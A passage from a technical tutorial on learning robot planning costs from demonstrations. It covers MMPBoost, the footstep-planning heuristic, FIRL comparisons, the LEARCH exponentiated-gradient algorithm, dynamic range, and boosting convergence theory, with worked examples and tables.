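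There were 301 such examples. The learner started from the feature maps of the robot's existing hand-tuned costing system and added classification trees with eight leaves. After a few rounds, its average loss was well below that of the hand-tuned system. In one example, the hand-tuned costs sent the robot off a narrow track and into dense woods to save distance, while the learned costs kept it on the track, as the operator had done.

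The loss curve covers eight rounds on an axis that runs from 4 to 13. If the loss field was the 0-or-1 version, which the researchers typically used, each value is the average number of cells where the planner left the operator's path. In that case, the average was still at least four cells after the last round. Those cells could be a detour into the trees or a parallel track one cell to the side.

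The comparison favours the learned system in two ways. The curve averages over the examples in the data set, and Ratliff and colleagues mention no held-out set for this experiment, so it may measure only how well the costs fit their own training data. The engineers had also tuned the old system to drive safely, not to match one operator's path cell by cell. The experiment shows that boosting can correct mistakes that weeks of tuning had left in place, but it does not show how the robot would have driven with the learned costs.

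### A cheap planner that guides a slow one

In the third experiment, the demonstrator was a footstep planner, which searches over a walking robot's individual foot placements. It produces good routes over rough ground, but it considers so many possible steps that it is often too slow to replan while the robot is moving. Ratliff and colleagues used MMPBoost to train a much simpler planner, which moves a point across a two-dimensional map, to reproduce the path of the robot's body. The simple planner then helped the footstep planner to search.

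It helped by supplying a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. A* first examines the partial plans with the lowest sum of cost so far and this estimate. If the heuristic is admissible, meaning that it is never too high, A* is guaranteed to find a lowest-cost plan. Straight-line distance is a common admissible choice, but it ignores the terrain, so the search can waste a lot of time in dead ends. A two-dimensional planner gives a better estimate if its costs are right, and until then engineers had set those costs by hand.

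The researchers ran the footstep planner on random height maps and recorded the body paths. MMPBoost then learned to turn a height map into costs, using ten-leaf regression trees. The resulting maps gave low costs to the middle of a flat platform and high costs to its edges, and they included low-cost channels through complicated ground. The researchers tested three ways of using the heuristic on a humanoid, HRP-2, and a four-legged robot, LittleDog. The first was A* with the heuristic unchanged. The second, which was the usual practice, was A* with the heuristic "inflated", or multiplied by about 2.5, to push the search towards the goal. The third was best-first search, which ignored the cost so far and followed the heuristic alone.

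The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets. The speed-up is the number of search nodes under the other heuristic divided by the number under the learned one. The extra cost is roughly the number of additional footsteps in the final plan, so a negative value favours the learned heuristic.

| Robot and search | Compared with | Speed-up | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, not inflated | Straight line | 123.39 (270.97) | 0.91 (10.08) |
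| Humanoid, not inflated | Hand-set costs | 20.31 (33.11) | −0.69 (6.7) |
| Humanoid, inflated | Straight line | 10.55 (17.51) | 9.82 (11.78) |
| Humanoid, inflated | Hand-set costs | 11.26 (32.07) | 2.55 (6.82) |
| Humanoid, best-first | Straight line | 272.99 (1601.62) | −609.66 (5315.03) |
| Humanoid, best-first | Hand-set costs | 6.4 (17.85) | 3.42 (37.97) |
| Four-legged, inflated | Straight line | 2.19 (2.24) | 3.69 (7.39) |
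| Four-legged, inflated | Hand-set costs | 3.51 (4.11) | −4.34 (8.93) |

The largest speed-up, which is not in the table, was for best-first search on the four-legged robot. Ratliff and colleagues report that the search needed on average about 1,100 times fewer nodes with the learned heuristic than with the straight-line heuristic.

Every average speed-up in the table is smaller than its standard deviation, so a few searches in which the other heuristic got badly stuck probably account for much of the gain. Averaging ratios also favors whichever method is in the denominator. For example, a search that is twice as fast on one map and half as fast on another has an average speed-up of 1.25. The direction of the result is still solid for the humanoid, because the learned heuristic was faster than both alternatives on all 90 held-out examples without inflation.

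In the inflated setting, which engineers actually used, MMPBoost made planning for the humanoid ten times faster than with the straight line, but the plans took nearly ten more footsteps. Compared with the hand-set costs, it gained about as much speed and added fewer than three footsteps. This seems the more useful comparison, because an engineer with a two-dimensional planner would already have had hand-set costs. The gains were much smaller on LittleDog, the four-legged robot. The researchers attributed this to orientation, which matters a lot when LittleDog plans its steps but which a moving point does not have.

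### The problem of irrelevant features

All three experiments started from features that there was good reason to expect would be useful. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) addresses the case where most of the available features are irrelevant. Its algorithm, FIRL, learns rewards and builds its features as logical conjunctions of simpler ones, such as "in the right lane and at speed 4". It alternates between two steps. The first assigns a reward to every state so that the expert's actions are optimal and the rewards stay close to what the current features can express. The second fits new conjunctions to those rewards.

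In a supplement to the paper, Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with MMPBoost on a simulated highway. A "lawful" expert avoided driving fast in the right lane, and an "outlaw" expert drove fast except near police cars. The researchers gave MMPBoost trees of depth 5 and ran it for 8 rounds, having tried other settings. They also tried two variants that started with a single feature and could add the others only through the trees. Variant S started with the indicator for speed 1, which they knew was relevant, and variant L started with the indicator for the middle lane. Both ran for 16 rounds.

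The table shows how often each learned policy chose a different action from the expert's, how far its average features were from the expert's, and its average speed.

| Method | Lawful: errors | Feature distance | Speed | Outlaw: errors | Feature distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 | 0% | 0 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost, variant S | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
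| MMPBoost, variant L | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| Linear MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

Standard MMPBoost was no better than linear MMP. Both drove a short distance and then slowed to speed 1. Variant S matched the lawful expert's average speed exactly, but its policy sometimes drove fast in the right lane, and its outlaw counterpart often drove fast near police cars. Matching the average speed therefore doesn't show that the learner picked up the intended behaviour.

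Levine and colleagues gave two reasons. MMPBoost has no mechanism for telling relevant features from irrelevant ones, and its classifiers use only the example path and the current optimal path, whereas FIRL's optimisation covers the whole state space.

The point about two paths holds for each classifier but is too strong for the algorithm as a whole, because the planner finds a new path after each refit. Mistakes elsewhere on the map can therefore still enter the training data, as the one about rock did in the additive example. The refit in step 1 also runs the planner many times, but most of those paths are used only to adjust the weights of existing features. A new classifier learns from just one loss-augmented path per demonstration, even when several tie, as A and B did on the flat map. After eight rounds, the classifiers have learned from at most eight rival paths per demonstration.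 FIRL considers more of the map, but its first step would need a million rewards for a terrain map with a million cells, while MMPBoost needs only a planner.

A tree does select features, by splitting on those that best separate its examples, but an irrelevant feature can separate a small number of examples by chance. Suppose two paths differ in only six cells, and a feature is a coin toss in each cell. The probability that it separates the paths perfectly, in either direction, is 1/32. Among 100 such features, the chance that at least one does so is 96 per cent. More demonstrations make these accidents rarer. Linear MMP gives a weight to every original feature from the start, relevant or not. Removing most of them from the linear part helped, as both variants show, but it did not produce the right driving rules, so the trees must also have contributed to the problem.

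It is less clear how much this matters for robots on rough ground. The photograph experiment had seven features, nearly all of them informative. In the highway test, which FIRL's designers ran themselves, the expert followed crisp rules that are easy to express as conjunctions.

A year later, *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, by Levine, Popović and Koltun, reported a broader comparison that also included LEARCH. One task was a grid of coloured objects in which only two colours affected the reward. On a 32-by-32 grid, two colours gave 128 yes-no features and twelve gave 768. The paper's own algorithm, GPIRL, learns how relevant each feature is. Across the tasks, GPIRL, FIRL and a linear maximum entropy method consistently outperformed MMPBoost and LEARCH.

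The linear method's advantage comes partly from the experiment's design. Many of the demonstrations came from a noisy policy of exactly the kind that GPIRL and the maximum entropy method assume, and margin methods don't model such noise. FIRL doesn't either, and Levine and colleagues thought that suboptimal examples had probably hurt it. It still did better than MMPBoost and LEARCH, so noise alone is unlikely to explain those two methods' results.

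## Exponentiated updates that keep costs positive

The later LEARCH algorithm keeps costs positive without MMPBoost's inner loop. It adds its regressors to the log-cost and gives the planner the exponential of the result, which is always positive. Each correction therefore multiplies the cost of some terrain instead of adding to it.

### Why planners need positive costs

Dijkstra's algorithm always extends the lowest-cost partial path, and once it selects a path to a cell, it treats that path's cost as final. This is safe if no cost is negative, because any other route to the cell would have to continue from a partial path that already costs at least as much. But suppose a direct move to the goal costs 2, while a detour costs 3 for its first step and −2 for its second. The algorithm returns the direct move and misses the detour, which has a total cost of 1.

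A worse problem on a grid is that negative costs can leave no lowest-cost path. If the costs of two neighbouring cells add up to less than zero, a path can step back and forth between them, lowering its total cost each time. Ratliff and colleagues consider only paths that never revisit a cell, which makes the minimum well defined again. But finding that minimum is much harder, and neither Dijkstra nor A* solves this problem.

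A* also needs costs to stay above zero for its heuristic to be useful. If every cell costs at least 0.1, then 0.1 times the minimum number of moves to the goal is an admissible estimate of the remaining cost. If any cell could cost zero, the only admissible estimate based on distance is zero, which reduces A* to Dijkstra's algorithm.

Linear MMP's repairs are hard to apply to a sum of trees because each one would need another regressor, as noted for MMPBoost. A cruder fix is to truncate the costs by raising every value below some minimum to that minimum. All the truncated terrain then has the same cost, and a small upward correction has no effect where the underlying value is far below the minimum.

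### A penalty that rules out zero

Exponentiated gradient descent, which Ratliff and colleagues credit to Kivinen and Warmuth (1997), keeps a list of weights positive without any repairs. It differs from ordinary gradient descent in a single term. With gradient $g_t$ and step size $\alpha_t$, an ordinary step solves

$$w_{t+1}=\arg\min_w\; g_t^T(w-w_t)+\frac{1}{2\alpha_t}\|w-w_t\|^2 .$$

The first term approximates the change in the objective. The second penalises large moves, because the approximation is only reliable near $w_t$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the familiar rule $w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha_t g_t$.

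Exponentiated gradient descent replaces the squared distance with an unnormalised Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(w,w_t)=\sum_j\Big(w_j\log\frac{w_j}{w_{t,j}}-w_j+w_{t,j}\Big).$$

The ordinary KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This version also works for positive numbers that do not add up to 1. It is zero when $w=w_t$ and positive otherwise, and its derivative with respect to $w_j$ is $\log(w_j/w_{t,j})$. The new weights therefore satisfy

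$$g_{t,j}+\frac{1}{\alpha_t}\log\frac{w_j}{w_{t,j}}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_{t+1,j}=w_{t,j}\,e^{-\alpha_t g_{t,j}} .$$

The update multiplies each positive weight by an exponential, which is also positive, so no weight can reach zero. This follows from the penalty, whose derivative goes to minus infinity as $w_j$ approaches zero, so raising a weight slightly from zero always lowers the objective.

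The penalty also depends on relative changes. Raising a weight from 1 to 2 gives a divergence of 0.39, but raising one from 10 to 11 gives only 0.05, although the squared distance is 1 in both cases. Large weights can therefore move further in a single step.

If all the weights start at 1, then after several steps each weight is the exponential of the negative sum of its gradient steps. A program can keep this running sum, as in ordinary gradient descent, and exponentiate it whenever it needs the weights.

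### From weights to a cost function

To carry the rule over to functions, LEARCH treats the cost at each feature vector as if it were a weight. With the functional gradient $g_t$, the rule becomes $c_{t+1}(x)=c_t(x)\,e^{-\alpha_t g_t(x)}$. Since the gradient of MMP consists of spikes, a regressor $h_t$ again stands in for $-g_t$:

$$c_{t+1}(x)=c_t(x)\,e^{\alpha_t h_t(x)},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \log c_{t+1}(x)=\log c_t(x)+\alpha_t h_t(x).$$

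Ratliff and colleagues reach this rule by analogy and leave out a formal derivation in function space, which they describe as quite technical.

Exponentiated gradient descent is known for coping well with large numbers of irrelevant features, because it quickly raises a few useful weights and shrinks the rest. Those results don't carry over directly to LEARCH, which raises and shrinks the costs of different kinds of terrain instead of feature weights. LEARCH therefore favours a cost function with a few very high-cost kinds of terrain and many low-cost ones, but that function can still depend on every feature. LEARCH was also among the weaker methods in Levine and colleagues' 2011 comparison, which included a task where most features were irrelevant.

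In 2007, Ratliff and colleagues used the exponentiated rule to choose among 2,496 grasp configurations for a robot hand. They point out that the best-scoring grasp is the same with or without the exponential, because the program compares single scores. A planner adds costs along a path, so the exponential can change its decision. Suppose two routes have two cells each, with log-costs of 0 and 2 on the first route and 1 and 1 on the second. The log-costs have equal sums, but the first route costs 8.4 and the second costs 5.4, so the planner avoids the route with the high-cost cell.

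### The LEARCH algorithm

The algorithm takes $N$ demonstrations with their loss fields, a type of regressor, a number of rounds $T$ and a schedule of step sizes. With $s_t$ for the log-cost after $t$ rounds, its lines are:

1. Set $s_0(x)=0$ for every feature vector $x$.
2. For $t=0,1,\dots,T-1$, carry out lines 3 to 8.
3. Start an empty data set $D$.
4. For each demonstration $i$, carry out lines 5 and 6.
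5. Give every cell $j$ the loss-augmented cost $e^{s_t(f_{ij})}-l_{ij}$, and run the planner to get the visitation counts $\mu_{ij}^*$.
6. For every cell $j$, add two examples to $D$: the features $f_{ij}$ with label +1 and weight $\mu_{ij}^*$, and the same features with label −1 and weight $\mu_{ij}$.
7. Fit a regressor $h_t$ to $D$.
8. Set $s_{t+1}=s_t+\alpha_t h_t$.
9. Return the cost function $e^{s_T}$.

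Line 1 gives all terrain a cost of 1. Only line 5 of the training loop uses the exponential, so neither the planner nor the regression program has to change. In line 6, a cell that neither path visits gets two examples of weight zero, which a program can leave out. With a step size of 0.2, line 8 raises the cost by 22 per cent where the regressor outputs +1 and lowers it by 18 per cent where it outputs −1.

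If the regressor's outputs always lie between −1 and 1, the cost can't fall below the exponential of minus the sum of the step sizes. A* can therefore use this positive lower bound in its heuristic, but after many rounds the bound may be too small to be useful. Fifty rounds with a step size of 0.2 allow costs as low as 0.00005.

### The example with larger steps

In the map with road, shrub and rock, a step size of 0.2 was small enough for additive boosting to keep the road cost positive. The next table repeats the example with a step size of 0.6 and the same two-leaf trees and tie-breaking rule. As before, the loss of 0.8 is subtracted from each of the costs of A and B.

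| | Shrub cost | Road cost | Rock cost | Expert path | A, less loss | B, less loss | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 2.80 |
| Additive, round 1 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 5.60 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Additive, round 2 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | −1.20 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0 |
| Exponentiated, round 1 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 3.29 | 6.49 | 1.40 | 1.90 |
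| Exponentiated, round 2 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.81 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0 |

The additive and exponentiated versions fit the same two trees as before, and each tree lowers the cost of road. The road cost falls to 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2 in the additive version and to $e^{-1.2}$, or about 0.30, in the exponentiated version.

If paths cannot revisit a cell, the additive result also has an objective of zero and satisfies the margin requirements, but a planner can't use it. The exponentiated costs are valid, and they make the expert path's total cost 2.19 lower than each rival's, where the margin requires 0.8. In a third round, the loss-augmented path would be the expert path, so training would stop.

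### Whether each step reduces the objective

Ratliff and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 shows that the exponentiated rule moves the cost function downhill when it uses the exact gradient. Suppose that $g$ is an ordinary function, that $c$ is positive everywhere, and that the step size is $\alpha>0$. The update changes the cost by $v(x)=c(x)\,(e^{-\alpha g(x)}-1)$, and the theorem is that this change has a positive inner product with the negative gradient:

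$$-\int g(x)\,v(x)\,dx=\int c(x)\,g(x)\,\big(1-e^{-\alpha g(x)}\big)\,dx>0 ,$$

unless the gradient is zero.

The bracket has the same sign as $g(x)$, because $e^{-\alpha g(x)}$ is less than 1 where $g(x)$ is positive and greater than 1 where $g(x)$ is negative. The product of $g(x)$ and the bracket is therefore positive wherever $g(x)$ is nonzero. Since $c(x)$ is positive too, the integrand is never negative, and it is zero only where the gradient is zero.

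For a smooth objective, it follows that a short enough step reduces the objective. The MMP objective isn't smooth where paths tie, and there a subgradient doesn't always point downhill. A more serious gap is that LEARCH never takes the step in the theorem, because it replaces $-g$ with a regressor. For a small step, the objective then changes by about

$$-\frac{\alpha_t}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j(\mu_{ij}^*-\mu_{ij})\,c_t(f_{ij})\,h_t(f_{ij}).$$

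Each cell affects the objective in proportion to its current cost $c_t(f_{ij})$, but LEARCH weights cells only by their visitation counts when it fits the regressor. A regressor that is right about many low-cost cells and wrong about a few high-cost ones can therefore make the objective worse.

For example, suppose the expert path crosses four cells of grey road that cost 1 each and one cell of green swamp that costs 10. The planner's path crosses four cells of green grass that cost 1 each and one cell of grey rock that costs 8. A tree that outputs +1 for green and −1 for grey gives the desired direction of cost change in eight of the ten cells. An exponentiated step of 0.1 raises the cost of the expert path from 14 to 14.7 and lowers the cost of the planner's path from 12 to 11.7. Leaving the loss aside, the gap between the paths grows from 2 to 3. An additive update with the same tree and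 step would reduce it to 1.4.

### The missing factor and the loss of convexity

LEARCH updates the log-cost $s(x)$ using $g(x)$, whereas ordinary gradient descent on $s(x)$ would use $c(x)\,g(x)$, by the chain rule, because $c(x)=e^{s(x)}$. LEARCH leaves out the factor $c(x)$ because the KL derivation takes the gradient with respect to the cost, and the exponential comes from the penalty. The table shows how each rule changes costs of 0.1, 1 and 10 when $\alpha g(x)$ is −0.1, which raises the cost, or 0.1, which lowers it.

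| Rule | 0.1, pushed up | 1, pushed up | 10, pushed up | 0.1, pushed down | 1, pushed down | 10, pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive boosting | 0.200 | 1.100 | 10.1 | 0 | 0.900 | 9.9 |
| LEARCH | 0.111 | 1.105 | 11.1 | 0.090 | 0.905 | 9.0 |
| Gradient descent on the log-cost | 0.101 | 1.105 | 27.2 | 0.099 | 0.905 | 3.7 |

An additive update doubles the lowest cost or reduces it to zero, but hardly changes the highest. With the chain-rule factor included, the lowest cost barely changes, while the highest nearly triples or falls by almost two thirds. Under LEARCH's rule, all three costs change by about the same percentage, so a single step size can suit both low-cost and high-cost terrain. The swamp example shows a drawback of leaving the factor out of the weights, since including it would have given the two high-cost cells the most weight in the regression.

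The exponential also affects convexity, because the MMP objective is convex in the cost but not in the log-cost. Suppose that the expert path costs 2, its only rival is a single cell with log-cost $s$, and the loss is zero. The objective is then $2-e^s$ until the rival costs as much as the expert path, and zero after that. It is 1 at $s=0$ and 0 at $s=\log 2$, so if it were convex, it would be at most 0.5 halfway between them. Its value there is $2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.59.

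If the log-cost can be any function, every positive cost function corresponds to exactly one log-cost, and small changes in one are small changes in the other. A local minimum in the log-cost is therefore also a local minimum among positive cost functions, and because the objective is convex in the cost, it is a global minimum. This argument fails when the form of the log-cost is restricted. For instance, the average of two cost functions with linear log-costs usually doesn't have a linear log-cost, so a learner restricted to such functions could get stuck in a local minimum.

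### Negative costs during training

The exponential guarantees positive costs when the robot uses the cost function, but line 5 of the algorithm subtracts the loss field before planning, and the result can easily be negative. All costs start at 1, and Ratliff and colleagues' usual loss field rises to 1 far from the expert path. Distant cells therefore start with a loss-augmented cost of about zero, which becomes negative as soon as their cost falls. The road, shrub and rock example avoided the problem because its loss was only 0.2 per cell.

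Ratliff and colleagues' listing passes the loss-augmented costs straight to the planner. Their description of linear MMP sets a minimum for the costs, but that minimum applies before the loss is subtracted. Hengel's *Long-Term Motion Prediction in Traffic* (2020) describes a later implementation that runs Dijkstra's algorithm on cost minus loss, with a loss that approaches 1 far from the demonstration. In her linear version, the starting cost map is a sum of 16 bell-shaped bumps, and the cost between the bumps can be close to zero. Negative values therefore seem hard to avoid, but her description of the algorithm also gives no rule for them. However the program handled any negative values, LEARCH still learned, and it needed fewer demonstrations than the other methods she compared.

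The simplest remedy is to replace any loss-augmented cost below a small positive threshold with that threshold. This subtracts less than the full loss on low-cost terrain far from the expert path, so training enforces a smaller margin there. Shrinking the whole loss field also helps, but it reduces the margin everywhere.

Another remedy, which needs no minimum, redefines the loss of a path as the number of the expert's cells that it misses. If the expert path has $n$ cells and another path crosses $k$ of them, the loss is $n-k$. Subtracting $n-k$ from the cost of the path is the same as adding 1 for each of the $k$ shared cells and then subtracting $n$. The planner can ignore $n$ because it is the same for all paths. The only change needed is to add 1 to the cost of every cell on the expert path, so no cost decreases. The drawback is that a path one cell to the side of the expert's gets the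 same loss as a path through a distant swamp.

### Log-linear LEARCH

The simplest version of LEARCH uses linear regressors, $h_t(x)=u_t^Tx$. A sum of linear functions is linear, so the cost function is always $c(x)=e^{w^Tx}$, with one weight per feature however many rounds it has been trained for. Theorem 4.1 gives the update of these weights under weighted least squares:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\,C_t^{-1}g_t,\qquad C_t=\sum_{i=1}^N F_i\,\mathrm{diag}(\mu_i+\mu_i^*)\,F_i^T,$$

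where $\eta_t$ is the step size and $g_t=\sum_i F_i(\mu_i-\mu_i^*)$ is the expert's summed features minus the planner's. (Ratliff and colleagues also divide $g_t$ by $N$, which only rescales the step.) The theorem follows directly from the least-squares solution given earlier for linear regressors, because the sum of labelled, weighted feature vectors in that solution is $-g_t$.

Ratliff and colleagues call $C_t$ an adaptive whitening matrix. Whitening rescales and recombines features so that they have similar sizes and are uncorrelated. The matrix adapts because the planner's paths change from round to round. It removes the effect of units and also helps with features that are nearly copies of one another, such as a photograph and a blurred version of it.

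Suppose the expert path crosses ten road cells with brightness 0.6 and blurred brightness 0.5. The planner's path crosses ten cells of open ground with brightness 0.4 and the same blurred brightness. Without whitening, the step changes only the weight on brightness, because the blurred values cancel. It makes bright cells cheaper, wherever they are. The least-squares regressor has to output −1 on the road and +1 on the ground, and its solution is

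$$h(x)=10\,(x_{\text{blurred}}-x_{\text{bright}}).$$

This regressor lowers the cost of cells that are brighter than their surroundings, which describes a pale road much better. The difference between the two features is small compared with the features themselves, but multiplying by $C_t^{-1}$ amplifies it.

Unlike log-linear LEARCH, Hengel's linear version exponentiates the weights and leaves the cost as a weighted sum of features, which is closer to the original exponentiated gradient descent. Its weights stay positive, so a feature with positive values can only raise a cell's cost. In log-linear LEARCH, weights can have either sign, so a feature can also lower the cost.

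Still, the exponential can't replace nonlinear regressors. With brightness as the only feature besides a constant, a log-linear cost fails on the road, shrub and rock map just as a linear one does. Multiplying the two earlier conditions, $6\,c(0.5)\le4\,c(0.2)$ and $6\,c(0.5)\le4\,c(0.8)$, gives

$$36\,c(0.5)^2\le16\,c(0.2)\,c(0.8).$$

If $c(b)=e^{a+kb}$, then $c(0.2)\,c(0.8)=e^{2a+k}=c(0.5)^2$, so the condition becomes 36 ≤ 16, which is false.

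### Comparison with linear MMP

Ratliff and colleagues compared log-linear LEARCH with linear MMP on satellite images, using only blurred copies of the greyscale image as features. The planner trained by linear MMP took the shortest path, as in the MMPBoost test on a grey photograph. Log-linear LEARCH needed only six rounds to find a cost function that reproduced the expert's behaviour well on a held-out region. It also reached a much better value of the training objective within 20 rounds than linear MMP did in 300.

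Whitening, rather than the exponential, could account for part of the difference in speed, because blurred copies of one image are strongly correlated. In this experiment, log-linear LEARCH used the whitening matrix, while linear MMP used ordinary subgradient steps followed by projection.

Another experiment makes a fairer comparison because the researchers trained the linear cost function by boosting linear regressors too. The main remaining differences were log-linear LEARCH's exponential and the truncation that kept the linear function's costs positive. This experiment also used richer features, including colour classes, texture and measurements from several spectral bands. Log-linear LEARCH again did better, this time in validation loss, which the researchers plotted for up to 150 rounds. They describe the difference as significant but give no statistical test.

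### Dynamic range

Ratliff and colleagues attribute the improvement to dynamic range, the ratio between the highest and lowest costs that a cost function assigns. With a ratio of 1,000, a planner will cross hundreds of extra road cells to avoid one cell of the worst terrain. With a ratio close to 1, it takes nearly the shortest path regardless of the terrain. Ratliff and colleagues consider a very large range natural in robotics, and the KL penalty favours cost functions with such a range.

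A linear cost can't easily reach such a range because it must be positive on every cell, including unusual ones. Let $z$ measure how much brighter a cell is than its surroundings. Suppose open ground has $z=0$, roads have $z=1$, and a few bright roofs have $z=3$. A linear cost $a-kz$ that favours roads must be positive on the roofs too, so $a$ must exceed $3k$. The cost of ground is then less than 1.5 times the cost of road, so the planner never chooses a road route that is more than 50 per cent longer than the direct route over open ground. With the log-linear cost $e^{-kz}$, the ratio of ground to road is $e^k$, which can be as large as needed to fit the demonstrations.

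This may be why log-linear LEARCH reproduced the expert's behaviour so well on the blurred images, even though, like a linear cost, it cannot favour both pale tracks on dark ground and dark tracks on pale ground.

For trees, the advantage has more to do with speed. Additive boosting can raise the cost of some terrain from 1 to 1,000, but with tree outputs of at most 1 and a step size of 0.2, it needs at least 4,995 rounds, compared with 35 for the exponentiated version. *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, an online summary of the project by Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues, attributes the wider range of costs to both the exponential and richer function spaces.

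A wide range also makes mistakes on unfamiliar terrain worse. With $k=2$ in the example, the ground costs about seven times as much as the road, which seems reasonable. But a cell of bright roof costs only 1/55 as much as a cell of road, so the planner will take a long detour to cross a roof cell.

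## What is proved about convergence

A proof about LEARCH could show that the training objective keeps falling, that it reaches its lowest possible value, or that the planner then behaves well on new terrain. These are separate claims, because an objective can fall in every round and still level off above that value, and a cost function that fits every training map can still lead the planner to a poor route on a new one.

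For linear MMP, Ratliff and colleagues proved results in 2007 on both convergence to the objective's minimum and generalization to new examples. Boosting is harder to analyse because each round steps along a regressor fitted to the gradient instead of the gradient itself. In 2011, Grubb and Bagnell knew of no convergence results for boosted MMP, and their paper aimed to prove some for convex objectives in general.

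### The edge of a set of regressors

Boosting can only work as fast as its regressors can match the gradient, and Grubb and Bagnell measure the match by an angle. A set of regressors has edge $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, if for every gradient $\nabla$ that the algorithm has to fit, the set contains a regressor $h$ with

$$\langle\nabla,h\rangle\ge\gamma\,\|\nabla\|\,\|h\| .$$

In their notation, $h$ approximates the gradient and the algorithm subtracts it, whereas LEARCH fits the negative gradient and adds it. The length $\|h\|$ is the root-mean-square value of $h$ over the training cells, so $\gamma$ is the cosine of the largest possible angle between the gradient and the regressor closest to it in direction. An edge of 1 means that some regressor always points exactly along the gradient. For regressors fitted by least squares, the corresponding condition is that the squared error is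 at most $1-\gamma^2$ times the squared length of the gradient. With an edge of 0.3, each fit removes at least 9 per cent of that squared length.

In the first additive round on the road, shrub and rock map, the gradient has size 1 on ten cells and is zero on the four rock cells. The tree outputs −1 or +1 on all 14 cells and has the right sign on the ten, so the cosine is $\sqrt{10/14}$, or about 0.85. Linear functions of brightness, even with a constant term, have an edge of zero on the same map, because a gradient of +3 on each shrub and rock cell and −4 on each road cell is orthogonal to all of them.

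If the edge is positive for every possible gradient, sums of regressors can assign any values to cells with different features. Otherwise, some gradient would be orthogonal to every regressor, so its edge would be zero. When the edge is always positive, the "lowest possible value" in the theorems is therefore the lowest that any function of the features could achieve.

For classifiers, Grubb and Bagnell show that a positive edge is equivalent to the usual requirement in boosting, that some classifier always does better than chance by a fixed amount. But the guaranteed edge can be much smaller than that amount. If some classifier always gets at least 60 per cent of the weight right, the guaranteed edge is 0.2 divided by the square root of the number of training points, which is 0.002 for 10,000 points.

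The problem is worse on maps because a regressor changes costs everywhere, while the gradient is zero on most cells. Suppose 200 cells out of a million lie on exactly one of the two paths, and a classifier labels 60 per cent of those 200 correctly. The cosine over the whole map is then $0.2\sqrt{200/1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 0.003. This definition of the edge therefore lowers a regressor's score for generalising, even though generalisation is the reason for using a regressor.

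### A rate for smooth objectives

Grubb and Bagnell's fastest rate needs an objective that curves upwards everywhere, but not too sharply. An objective $R$ is $\lambda$-strongly convex and $\Lambda$-strongly smooth if, for any two functions $f$ and $f'$,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|f'-f\|^2\le R[f']-R[f]-\langle\nabla R[f],f'-f\rangle\le\frac{\Lambda}{2}\|f'-f\|^2 .$$

The expression in the middle is the height of the objective at $f'$ above its tangent at $f$. With a step size of $1/\Lambda$, ordinary boosting satisfies

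$$R[f_T]-R[f^*]\le\Big(1-\frac{\gamma^2\lambda}{\Lambda}\Big)^T\big(R[f_0]-R[f^*]\big)$$

after $T$ rounds, where $f^*$ minimises the objective. Grubb and Bagnell present this as a generalisation of a 2002 result by Rätsch, Mika and Warmuth, whose rate also depended on the number of regressors and training examples.

The proof has two steps. By smoothness, a round lowers the objective by at least $\gamma^2\|\nabla\|^2/(2\Lambda)$. By strong convexity, $\|\nabla\|^2$ is at least $2\lambda$ times the remaining gap, so each round removes at least a fraction $\gamma^2\lambda/\Lambda$ of the gap. (The printed proof loses the square on $\gamma$ partway through, but the theorem has it.)

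With an edge of 0.3 and $\lambda/\Lambda=0.1$, the gap shrinks by at least 0.9 per cent per round, so it halves within about 77 rounds and falls to 1 per cent of its initial size within about 510. Doubling the edge to 0.6 reduces the halving time to 19 rounds, and exact gradients would reduce it to 7.

### Flat facets and kinks

The MMP objective satisfies neither condition. Suppose the expert path costs 2, its only rival costs $s$, and the loss is zero. The objective is $2-s$ for $s<2$ and zero for larger $s$. Both pieces are straight lines, so $\lambda$ is zero. At $s=2$ the slope jumps from −1 to 0, which no finite $\Lambda$ allows. A penalty on large costs would make the objective strongly convex but wouldn't remove the kink.

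Kinks alone do not prevent convergence. Ratliff and colleagues showed that on the linear MMP objective, which also has kinks, the subgradient method with a constant step size $\alpha\le1/\lambda$ converges at a linear rate to a region around the best weights. A linear rate means that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The penalty on the weights provides the strong convexity that this result needs. If no subgradient near the minimum is longer than $C$, the region has a radius of $C\sqrt{\alpha/\lambda}$. For example, with $C=1$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the radius is about 0.32, and a step size 100 times smaller reduces it to about 0.03. Convergence becomes a problem when an algorithm with a kinked objective also has to replace its subgradients with regressors.

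### Two points that plain boosting cannot both correct

Grubb and Bagnell demonstrate this with an objective that depends on a function's values at only two points:

$$R[f]=2\,|f(x_1)|+|f(x_2)| .$$

The minimum is zero, reached when $f$ is zero at both points. Each regressor outputs −1 or +1 at one point and 0 at the other. The gradient has size 2 at $x_1$ and size 1 at $x_2$, so the regressor that best matches it is always one that is nonzero at $x_1$. Plain boosting therefore never changes $f(x_2)$. It keeps correcting $f(x_1)$, even when $f(x_1)$ is close to zero and each step only overshoots.

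The regressors do not cause the failure, since they have an edge of 0.71 and the right sum of two of them would reach the minimum. Exact subgradient steps would also work, because each step changes both values.

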